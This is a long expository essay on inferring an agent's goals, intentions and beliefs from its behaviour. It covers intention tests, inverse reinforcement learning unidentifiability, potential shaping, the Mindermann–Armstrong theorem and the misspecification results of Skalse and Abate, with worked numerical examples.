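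The two programs make very different predictions once a short cut appears. If the man could get his result on day 40 without doing any more of the task, the program that models him as enjoying the task predicts that he will carry on. Rohin Shah, who introduced the essay when it appeared in a series on the Alignment Forum, noted that short records would not be a problem for an observer who knew a person's entire policy, because that observer would already know what the person does when there is a short cut.

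### Tests for separating ends from means

Suppose the man with the cash wants it either for itself or to pay his debt. An observer can try three tests to find out which.

1. She can see whether he *stops* once he has the cash. If he goes home and does nothing further with it, the cash looks like the final end.
2. She can see whether he takes a *short cut* that leaves the cash out. His employer might offer to pay the creditor directly out of his wages. If he accepts and never goes to the bank, the cash was a means.
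3. She can see whether he *loses interest* in the cash when it no longer leads anywhere. If the creditor moves abroad and leaves no address, a man who only wanted to pay him has no further reason to go to the bank.

An observer who sees only one episode can use only the first of these. The others require situations that may never come up, so to use them she needs either luck or the ability to intervene.

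These tests resemble the marks of intention that the philosopher Michael Bratman described in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who intends a result works out how to bring it about, rejects options that would prevent it, and tracks his progress so that he can adjust. These marks distinguish the two men at the pump, who both know that the water is poisoned. If the pipe bursts, the man who wants the household dead looks for another way to poison them, while the man who only wants his wages reports the leak. If the household is about to go away for the week, that is a problem only for the first man.

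Ward and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formal definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been at least as good for it, provided that the other action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In simplified notation, with U for how well things go by the agent's own standards, the condition is:

expected U from what the agent did ≤ expected U from the alternative, with the outcome fixed as it was

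In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, as he knew he would. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and losing the garage costs him 3, so the fire leaves him 7 better off. If he could get the payment without a fire, he would be 10 better off, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were destroyed without a fire, he would gain nothing, which is worse than 7, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

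People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to reduce her tax. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 4, so that giving leaves her 5 better off. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, she would gain only 3, but with two she would gain 6. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make not giving at least as good as giving, and count everything in such a set as intended. Each of the three benefits belongs to one of these sets, but being on the mailing list doesn't, because it makes no difference to her.

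The definition also excludes results that the agent wanted but didn't affect. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal gets lost and a submarine sails into the mines by chance, the spy has got what he wanted but hasn't intentionally caused it.

By itself, this definition separates ends from side effects but not final ends from intermediate ones. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch beans, work an espresso machine and avoid being switched off to deliver a cup of coffee. It intends all of these results, but an observer can put them in order by guaranteeing them one at a time. If she gives the robot the beans, it skips fetching them but still works the machine, whereas if she delivers the coffee herself, it has no reason to do any of the steps.

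An observer usually doesn't know how much the agent values each outcome, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, in which the observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They proved that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such change and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Few people would meet these conditions, so a change in a person's behaviour is evidence of intention rather than proof. Ward and colleagues have applied the behavioural version to game-playing programs and a language model.

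### When one record is too thin

Often the observer has one record and can't wait for a better one. She can then get extra evidence from *counterfactual traces*, which are records of what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes using generated counterfactuals to analyse intention retrospectively. The analysis is meant to help decide responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

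Suppose a delivery robot in a hotel knocks over a vase while taking towels to a guest. A record of that one trip can't show whether the robot was aiming at the vase. An engineer could run the same program twenty times in a simulation of the corridor, with the vase in a different place each time. If the robot always takes the same path and hits the vase only when the vase is in the way, the breakage was a side effect. If it swerves towards the vase in 18 of the 20 runs, she has good reason to think the vase matters to it. To test whether the robot makes the trip in order to deliver the towels, she could also run the simulation with the towels already delivered and see whether it still sets out.

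The variations have to be relevant to the engineer's question. Changing the colour of the carpet twenty times would produce a lot of data but wouldn't help her answer it. She also needs to run the program that was in the robot that day, in a simulation that resembles the hotel closely enough.

We can't put a person back in the same situation and change one detail to see what he does. A court that wants to know whether a driver meant to hit a cyclist can only estimate what he would have done if the cyclist had been on the other side of the road. This is Weber's imaginary experiment. The estimate depends on the court's own assumptions, so it may add little to what the court already believed.

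### Where the tests fail

An agent can stop at a step because the next one isn't possible yet. For example, a man who plans to repay a debt might take the cash home on Friday and leave it in a drawer because his creditor is away until Monday. An observer who watches him only over the weekend will think he wanted to keep it. Watching for longer would correct this mistake, but the observer can't tell how long to wait from seeing the cash in the drawer.

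The short-cut test can go wrong in either direction. The man may refuse to have the debt taken out of his wages because he doesn't want his employer to know about it. He then goes to the bank as before, and seems to want the cash for its own sake. Conversely, a woman who loves cooking may accept a takeaway when she gets home late. She has bypassed the cooking, but that doesn't mean she normally cooks only to get fed.

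The test of losing interest can fail when an action has become a habit. A man who got up at six for forty years to catch a train may still do so after he retires, even though he has no train to catch and may not enjoy getting up early. Bratman's marks fail for a different reason with a student who sincerely says she intends to write an essay but never works out when, accepts every invitation and doesn't check her progress. Either she has no such intention or she has one and is bad at carrying it out, and her behaviour may not show which.

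Fixing an outcome can also change an agent's beliefs or goals. Suppose Bob is about to burn down his garage when his insurance company sends a letter promising to pay him whatever happens to the garage. He puts the petrol away. Perhaps he only wanted the money, or perhaps he wanted to be rid of the garage and now suspects that the company knows his plan. Ward and colleagues faced a similar problem when they added a sentence to a request to a language model, since the added words may have changed the model's goal.

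The observer can also be mistaken about how the agent sees the situation. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis would have stayed at home if his uncle had already been dead, so an observer who tests the case by supposing the uncle's death was already settled would find that Louis's behaviour changes, and might conclude that he ran the man over on purpose. But Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, and he killed his uncle by accident even though he wanted him dead.

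Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may believe that he would start again whatever he did. A program that assumed he valued smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including many hypothetical ones. They argue that even unlimited data about what he would do in hypothetical situations would not show whether he values smoking, and that people judge such cases using what they know about addiction.

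## Why many goals fit the same behaviour

The smoker's goals are hard to infer partly because he may be acting against his own interests. Suppose instead that an agent always does what best serves its goals, and that the observer knows this and also knows its whole policy. She still can't work out exactly what it wants, because many goals would lead such an agent to behave the same way.

The *planner* is the procedure, good or bad, that turns an agent's reward function into a policy. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows the planner and the planner is perfect. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have studied the harder case in which the observer doesn't know the planner.

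Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function that explains an agent's policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, hoped to use it to teach machines skilled behaviour by example and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. They also noted that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A goal is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would distinguish it from all other candidate goals. An agent's reward function therefore generally isn't identifiable from its policy.

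### Which rewards make a policy optimal

In the standard set-up, an agent is always in one of a fixed list of states. At each step it chooses an action, which leads to the next state with known probabilities, called the *dynamics* of the environment. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total discounted reward from any state.

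Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy π optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition like this:

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

- R is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- Pπ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy. Pa is the same table for an agent that takes action a instead.
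- I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The expression (I − γPπ)⁻¹R adds up the reward the agent gets now, the discounted reward it expects at the next step, and so on for ever. The result is the value of being in each state.

Multiplying these values by Pπ − Pa compares where the policy leads with where action a leads. If the result is never negative, the agent can't gain in any state by departing from its policy.

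Suppose the woodcutter can move directly between his kitchen, the yard and the shed, and his policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there. The condition then requires only that the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the yard's and the shed's. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen, 0.9 for the yard and 0 for the shed satisfy it, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9 in the same order.

Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero for any policy in any environment, and the condition only requires that it not be negative. Every policy is then optimal, because they all earn the same reward. A zero reward is useless as an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but the condition doesn't exclude it.

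Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes departures from the policy lose as much value as possible, while preferring rewards that are zero in most states. For the woodcutter, this would make the yard and the shed equally unattractive, although nothing he did suggests that they are. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell adopted these preferences to get a single answer.

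More data of the same kind doesn't help. Komanduru and Honorio found that the number of observations of the environment that is enough for their method grows roughly as n² log(nk) for n states and k actions. But even with that many, the method is only guaranteed to find a reward that makes the policy optimal, which may not be the agent's own reward.

### Paying for a step and taking the payment back

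Some rewards differ only in their units. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change its behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious way to change a reward without changing behaviour. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999. It applies to rewards for steps from one state to another, and uses a function Φ that assigns any number to each state, except that it must be 0 where the process ends. For each step, the new reward is:

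new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The man who withdraws cash to pay a debt can be in three states. In A he has no cash, in B he has it, and in C he has paid and the process ends. At A and B he can also wait. He gets a reward of 1 for moving from B to C and nothing for any other step, and γ is 0.9. We now set Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Old reward | New reward |
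|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B (withdraw cash) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B to C (pay debt) | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |

With the new rewards, the man still pays as soon as he has the cash, just as he would with the old ones, even though the new rewards look like those of someone who loves getting cash and hates parting with it. Once he has the cash, paying at once gives him −4, waiting one step and then paying gives −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1, and keeping the cash for ever gives −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5. From A, withdrawing the cash and paying is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before.

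The behaviour stays the same because the man gains 4.5 for reaching B and loses 5 when he leaves. If he leaves one step later, that 5 is worth 4.5 when discounted to the time he gained the 4.5, so the two cancel. If he stays, he loses 0.5 at each step, like interest on a loan. Over any complete course of action, these gains and losses cancel except for the Φ of the state he started in, which can't affect his choice because it is the same whatever he does from there.

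By the short-cut test, the man wants the cash as a means rather than a final end under both reward functions. If his employer offers to pay the creditor directly, he can go straight from A to C for a reward of 1. Potential shaping leaves that reward at 1, because Φ is 0 at both ends. Going to the bank is worth only 0.9, so he accepts the offer under either function. Yet the new rewards attach their largest number to getting the cash. An observer who infers a reward function and takes its largest number to be the final end can therefore get the goal wrong, even if the function fits the man's behaviour perfectly.

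The two reward functions lead to different behaviour if the man becomes less patient. If γ falls to 0.8 and the new rewards stay the same, keeping the cash for ever gives him a total discounted reward of −0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = −2.5. Paying gives him −4, so he keeps the cash. With the old rewards, he would still pay. The shaped rewards are equivalent to the old ones only at the discount factor used to construct them.

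### Watching the agent somewhere else

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the choice of units, from ambiguity that a different environment would remove. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y, which it passes whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, she learns that y matters to it and something about how much.

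An experimenter who can arrange the dynamics however she likes can provably discover the reward for each state to any precision, apart from units. She first gives the agent choices between pairs of states. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, so with eight states she needs three rounds. She finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of leading to the best state, that state is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

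Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many combinations of maze and settings, with the experimenter using only one maze each time. Even with the best combination, her estimate of at least one square's value was typically off by more than 5.

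A reward of zero everywhere fits the agent's behaviour after any number of experiments, because an agent with no preferences might happen to behave like one that has them. Amin and Singh reasonably require their method to succeed only for agents that care about something.

Comparing different discount factors can help as well. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that get a small bonus for keeping their choices random, so they choose better actions more often but don't always take the best one. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The observer learns four probabilities for each state, but they must add up to 1, so only three are independent, which gives her 30 facts in total. The ten missing numbers are the values the agent places on being in each state, and any choice of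 them leads to a reward function that explains the agent's behaviour. The agent's choices depend on both the immediate reward of an action and the future rewards it makes possible, and one policy isn't enough to separate the two.

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies can be enough to determine a reward function, except for an added constant. An observer can do this if two agents have the same reward function and favour randomness to a known degree, but have different discount factors or face sufficiently different dynamics. She can determine the scale of the reward because, knowing how strongly the agents favour randomness, she can infer how much reward they lose by an inferior choice from how often they make it. If the two environments are nearly alike, though, small errors in her estimates of the policies can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

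An observer can sometimes get the effect of changing a person's discount factor by changing the risk of interruption. Someone who doesn't mind waiting but faces a 10% risk at each step that everything will end will plan as if γ were 0.9. Raising the risk to 20% lowers the effective γ to 0.8. If the man with the cash then stops paying his debt, he has the second set of rewards. This inference only works if both policies come from the same reward function, and a person whose circumstances have become more dangerous may want different things.

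### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't

An observer often doesn't need to find the true reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together the reward functions that would produce the same data, for each kind of data. With unlimited data, an observer can identify the group that contains the true function but can't narrow it down further. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward *partially identifiable*. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if every function in the group would serve it equally well.

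As long as the woodcutter can use his kitchen, an observer can predict where he will go tomorrow without knowing whether the yard is worth 0.9 and the shed nothing, or the other way round. If someone locks the kitchen, the observer needs to know which is true, because the woodcutter would go to the yard in the first case and to the shed in the second.

Skalse and colleagues worked out how large these groups are. When a perfect planner reveals its optimal actions in every state, far more rewards fit than just the shaped versions of the true one. In the debt example, the reward for keeping the cash could be −100 instead of 0. The man never keeps the cash, so his behaviour doesn't show how much he would dislike keeping it.

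An observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes, provided the observer knows how the chance of a mistake depends on the reward it loses. Suppose the man chooses between paying and waiting with the consistency parameter β equal to 10. Under the original rewards, waiting one step loses him 0.1, so he prefers paying by only about 2.7 to 1 and will often be late. If waiting lost him 100, he would almost never be late. But the observer still can't detect potential shaping from his mistakes, because a delay also loses him 0.1 under the shaped rewards (−4.1 instead of −4).

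We also can't tell from an agent's mistakes which of an action's chance results it values. Suppose every cast an angler makes catches a trout or a perch with equal probability. A trout might be worth 10 to him and a perch nothing, each might be worth 5, or a perch might be worth 10 and a trout nothing. A cast is worth 5 on average in all three cases, so how readily he casts doesn't show which fish he wants. If someone restocks the lake with only trout, a cast is worth 10, 5 or 0, and in the last case he has no reason to cast.

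Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's probabilities change at all in the new environment, then for any value you choose, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the action that value. For example, if the proportion of trout rises from 50% to 51%, a cast could become worth 100, provided a trout was worth 4,755 and a perch −4,745. Those values fit the old behaviour because their average at equal odds is still 5.

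Those numbers are implausible for a real angler, and in practice the observer can rule them out using what she knew before she started watching. If she assumes that every fish is worth between 0 and 10, a cast on the new lake must be worth between 4.9 and 5.1. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but inferred goals can still be useful after a slight change. The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the result of an action, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

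The observer can learn more by asking the agent to compare courses of action. Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent compares every possible pair of sequences, including partial ones, and makes mistakes in a known way, its answers determine the reward for every step that can occur. In the debt example, the observer could ask the man to compare withdrawing the cash with doing nothing. Withdrawing it is worth 0 under the old rewards and 4.5 under the new ones. But he would have to judge the withdrawal without considering what he could do with the money afterwards. Most people would find that an odd question, because they usually want cash for what they can do with it.

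### Agents that don't discount at a constant rate

These results assume that an agent discounts at the same rate for every step. People often seem to discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. This makes the first delay matter more than later ones, so people can make a plan and then not want to carry it out.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home has 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile beforehand:

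−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once he has joined, exercising is the next step, and it no longer looks worthwhile:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

What he does depends on how he deals with this. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* one joins and then goes home, because he didn't expect to change his mind. A *sophisticated* one never joins, because he foresees that he wouldn't exercise. All three have the same rewards, but someone watching the naive one might think he wanted only to be a member.

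Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity is harmful here even if the observer knows which type of agent she is watching and exactly how he discounts. They consider slightly noisy versions of all three types, in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. In nearly all such environments, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but would make different behaviour optimal for an agent with a constant discount rate, unless that rate discounts the first delay by the same amount as the observed agent does. So a friend who wants to help the man do what he would choose if he were consistent can't rely on his behaviour alone.

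### Choosing the steps before looking for the goal

All these methods need someone to specify the states, the actions and the length of a time step in advance. Cao and colleagues, for example, assume that the observer knows the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, but not the reward. If she treats "withdraw the cash and pay the debt" as one action, her model has no state B, so she can't ask whether the man values having the cash. She could include longer units such as options, but she would have to choose those too.

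The choice of time step can also change the goal the observer infers. Suppose the woodcutter needs 50 swings to fill his shed, each swing has a reward of -0.01, and the full shed has a reward of 1. If the observer treats the morning as one step, the work has a total reward of 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, so a man who wants a full shed will do it.

Now suppose she treats each swing as a step and uses a discount factor of 0.9. The full shed is 50 steps away, so when the man starts it is worth only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The effort of the swings, discounted the same way, subtracts about 0.1. A perfect planner who wanted only a full shed would therefore stay indoors. The man is chopping, so she has to conclude that he values the swings themselves or the split logs.

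She could avoid this by using a discount factor of about 0.998 per swing, which comes to 0.9 over the whole morning. But to know she should do this, she needs to know whether he discounts by the swing or by the morning, and she can't learn that from fifty identical swings.

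## When the agent's rationality and beliefs are unknown too

Whether a woodcutter discounts future rewards by the swing or by the morning is a fact about his planner, as is any tendency to give up early or overrate his strength. An observer rarely knows such facts beforehand, so she has to infer them from the same behaviour she uses to infer his goals. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that she can't infer both from behaviour alone.

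### One policy, many planners

Their observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, π, so watching him any longer would teach her nothing. She has to find the right pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. A pair is *compatible* with what she knows if the planner turns the reward function into π, or p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman always opens her umbrella when it rains. At least three kinds of pair are compatible with this:

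| Planner | Reward for staying dry | Reward for getting wet | What she does in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Opens the umbrella |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Opens the umbrella |
| Ignores rewards | Any number | Any number | Opens the umbrella |

In the second row, she wants to get wet but always chooses the action that least serves her goals. The third row contains the whole proof of the theorem. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

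Changing the agent's environment, which helped when the observer knew the planner, doesn't help here. An agent that minimises −R takes the same route as one that maximises R in any maze, because −R is lowest exactly where R is highest. A planner that ignores rewards can also produce the same behaviour by having a fixed response for each maze. Asking the woman what she wants doesn't help either. If she wants to get wet but always picks the worst option by her own standards, she will say that she wants to stay dry, since the truth might lead someone to take away her umbrella.

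This matters to anyone who wants to help her. If we give her an umbrella and she wants to get wet, she ends up with −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If we take it away and she wants to stay dry, she also loses 2. If we toss a coin to decide, she loses 1 on average, whichever she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result to show that, in general, whatever a helper does, some compatible reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

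### Why simple explanations don't win

Nobody believes that the woman wants to get wet. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. The main claim in Mindermann and Armstrong's paper is that this rule isn't enough for an observer to reject explanations like this one as needlessly complicated.

They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. In the usual version of the rule, each extra bit in the program halves the explanation's prior probability, so an explanation whose program is 20 bits longer than its rival's starts out about a million times less probable. Their argument has three steps.

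1. Anyone with a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One combines a planner that always produces this policy with a reward of 0 for everything. Another gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
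3. The sensible pair has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the sensible pair is probably longer.

Even if the third step fails, the observer can't tell a goal from its opposite. Adding two minus signs to the sensible pair, one to the reward function and one to the planner, reverses its goal and hardly changes its length.

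The first two steps depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as "0" and everything else takes pages. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, in which a short program can reverse a sign or find the largest number in a list. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

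The third step is a conjecture. They couldn't prove it because a sensible pair is one that fits human judgements about rationality, which nobody can state precisely. Their evidence is that human bias is intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A complete planner would have to include the size of that effect for each good, such as chocolate or wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what is irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

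That seems convincing for people but less so for simpler agents. A table of every move a chess program would make is enormous, so the shortest program that produces those moves very likely searches for ways to win. Even the absurd explanation that the program has no goal and moves out of habit would then include a search for winning moves. Mindermann and Armstrong treat a planner only as a rule connecting rewards to policies, so their argument ignores how the planner works internally. An observer who could examine the program's workings would have evidence that its moves alone don't provide.

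### Assuming the agent is nearly rational

The usual response is to limit which planners the observer considers possible. If the woman with the umbrella is roughly rational, she doesn't always pick the worst option or ignore her own rewards. The observer can then use the model with the consistency parameter β, in which an agent picks better actions more often. Whether this is safe depends on what happens when the agent doesn't quite fit the model.

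In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. They found no mistake that is guaranteed to be harmless if the observer assumes that the agent is perfectly rational. Noisy rationality is a safer assumption, because she will still infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one as long as, in each situation, the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often.

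Suppose there are three roads to a man's house, and he takes the quickest on 40% of days and each of the others on 30%. An observer may think he is far more consistent than he is, but she will still conclude that he prefers the quickest road. If he instead takes the motorway on 60% of days because he keeps forgetting about the traffic jam, she will conclude that he likes the motorway even with the jam. She can therefore identify his preferred option when he makes random mistakes, but not when a bias leads him to choose a worse option most often.

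She also has to know how the agent discounts the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they are opposites. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, the reward function she infers is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

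The man with a debt shows how this can happen. His real goal gives him a reward of 1 for paying, and his discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. She can explain his behaviour with a potential-shaped version of his rewards, in which he gets 450 for withdrawing the cash, −50 for each step he keeps it and −499 for paying. At 0.9, keeping the cash for ever would give him a discounted total of −50 / 0.1 = −500, which is worse than −499, so he pays. But at his real discount factor of 0.89, the total would be −50 / 0.11, or about −455, which is better than paying. If she uses these rewards with his real discount factor to advise him, she will tell him never to pay.

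An observer would be unlikely to choose such strange numbers, and she could decide in advance to consider only small ones. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, but she would have to be sure that they still included the true one. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often sensible methods fail.

Their result about small errors in the observed behaviour needs a similar caution. Imagine one woman who chooses tea over coffee 51% of the time and another who chooses coffee 51% of the time. An observer whose figures are off by two percentage points could mistake one for the other. The 0-to-1 scale ignores how strong a preference is, so it places the two women as far apart as possible, although neither would much mind getting the other's drink. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification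 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their proof shows the problem only for rewards very close to zero, which few agents are likely to have.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more optimistic. It gives conditions under which a more accurate model of a person always leads to a more accurate reward function, and reports that small errors in the model did little harm in simulations where those conditions were likely to hold. Skalse and Abate object that the results assume a single best-fitting reward function, which usually doesn't exist, and that many of them depend on a technical condition that nobody has shown to be typical. The two sides also measure errors differently. It seems that an observer with a slightly wrong planner will often do well enough, but can't tell from the behaviour whether she is in one of the bad cases.

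### Learning biases where the goal is known

Instead of assuming a planner, an observer could learn it from tasks in which she already knows what the agent wants, so she would have more than behaviour to go on. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming that people make random mistakes doesn't favour either explanation. But if the student also underestimates how long it takes to do things she plainly wants to finish, the first explanation is much more likely.

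Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards. Some agents were rational, some short-sighted, and some over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Two kinds discounted hyperbolically. Each kind had a version that chose its moves with some randomness. The researchers inferred rewards from the agents' behaviour in several ways, then calculated how much of the best possible reward someone would get by pursuing the inferred rewards. These are the averages across all 12 kinds:

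| How the observer handles the planner | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starts from a rational planner and adjusts it | 86.4% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. That method was also the best at predicting what the agents would do. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of a rational agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from a rational planner. The planner and rewards it found together fitted the behaviour very well, even though the rewards were nearly useless.

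The success in the first row is limited. All five methods used a neural network that could only approximate planning, and the approximation hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. For a rational agent, the method with known rewards reached 86.9%, while an exact calculation that correctly assumed rationality reached 98.1%. The agents were also simulated, so the researchers knew their goals for certain.

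With real people, the observer might be wrong about the goals she thinks she knows. Suppose a teacher assumes that a pupil wants high marks in practice tests, when he wants to get outside as soon as possible. She will attribute his mistakes to carelessness. Later, when he hurries through something because he is bored, she will again conclude that he cares about the result but is careless.

The method also assumes that the agent plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different areas. Someone may be bad at estimating how long it takes to write a paper but very good at catching trains. An observer who learned how he plans by watching him catch trains would then wrongly infer that he wanted his papers to be late.

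Once an observer knows an agent's bias, the bias can reveal a goal that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent with two possible rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Assuming what people want

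People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One is that people are nearly rational. Another might be that people generally prefer to live, avoid pain and finish what they start.

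Under this approach, an observer should favour some reward functions over others for reasons besides simplicity. This explains why nobody thinks that the woman with the umbrella wants to get wet. It also helps an observer interpret the behaviour of the smoker whom Steinhardt and Evans described, since an observer who assumes that people value their health will suspect addiction.

An observer who makes a wrong assumption about what people value will mistake unusual goals for bad judgement. If she assumes that everybody values safety above excitement and sees a man climb a dangerous rock face, she will conclude that he can't estimate risk, and she may hide his boots to protect him. Watching him climb again won't correct her, because she will take each climb as further evidence of his poor judgement. She could ask him what he wants, but she might think his judgement is too poor for him to know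 what is good for him.

### A man drinks from a poisoned glass

Even an observer who knows that a man is perfectly rational may be unable to infer his goal if she doesn't know what he believes. If he drinks from a glass of poison, he may want to die, or he may be thirsty and think the glass contains water.

Let q be the probability he gives to its being poison, and let v be how much he values dying. A drink of water is worth 1 to him, and leaving the glass alone is worth 0. If he is rational, he drinks when:

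(1 − q) × 1 + q × v > 0

A man who gives death a value of −1,000 will drink only if he thinks the chance of poison is below 1 in 1,001, while a man who gives it a value of 5 will drink even if he is certain the glass is poisoned. An observer who sees him drink can't tell which of the many combinations of value and belief that would lead him to drink is the true one. She will infer a wish to die if she assumes he knows what is in the glass, and a mistake if she assumes he wants to live.

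Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the agent's beliefs about the dynamics as for his discount factor. If the observer is at all wrong about how the agent thinks his actions lead to results, she has no guarantee of coming within 0.5 of his true reward function. In the angler example, if she is slightly wrong about the odds he expects, some extreme values for trout and perch will fit his behaviour under her assumption but be badly wrong under his.

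An observer who can intervene has a much easier job. She can label the glass, and if the man then puts it down, he presumably wanted water. But she is relying on him to read the label, believe it and act sensibly on it, so she still needs assumptions about his planner.

### Predicting what an agent believes

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an AI system's behaviour reveals if the observer already knows its goal and can assume it is rational, so that she has to infer only its beliefs. They wanted to know whether she could predict what the system would do in circumstances she had never seen it in.

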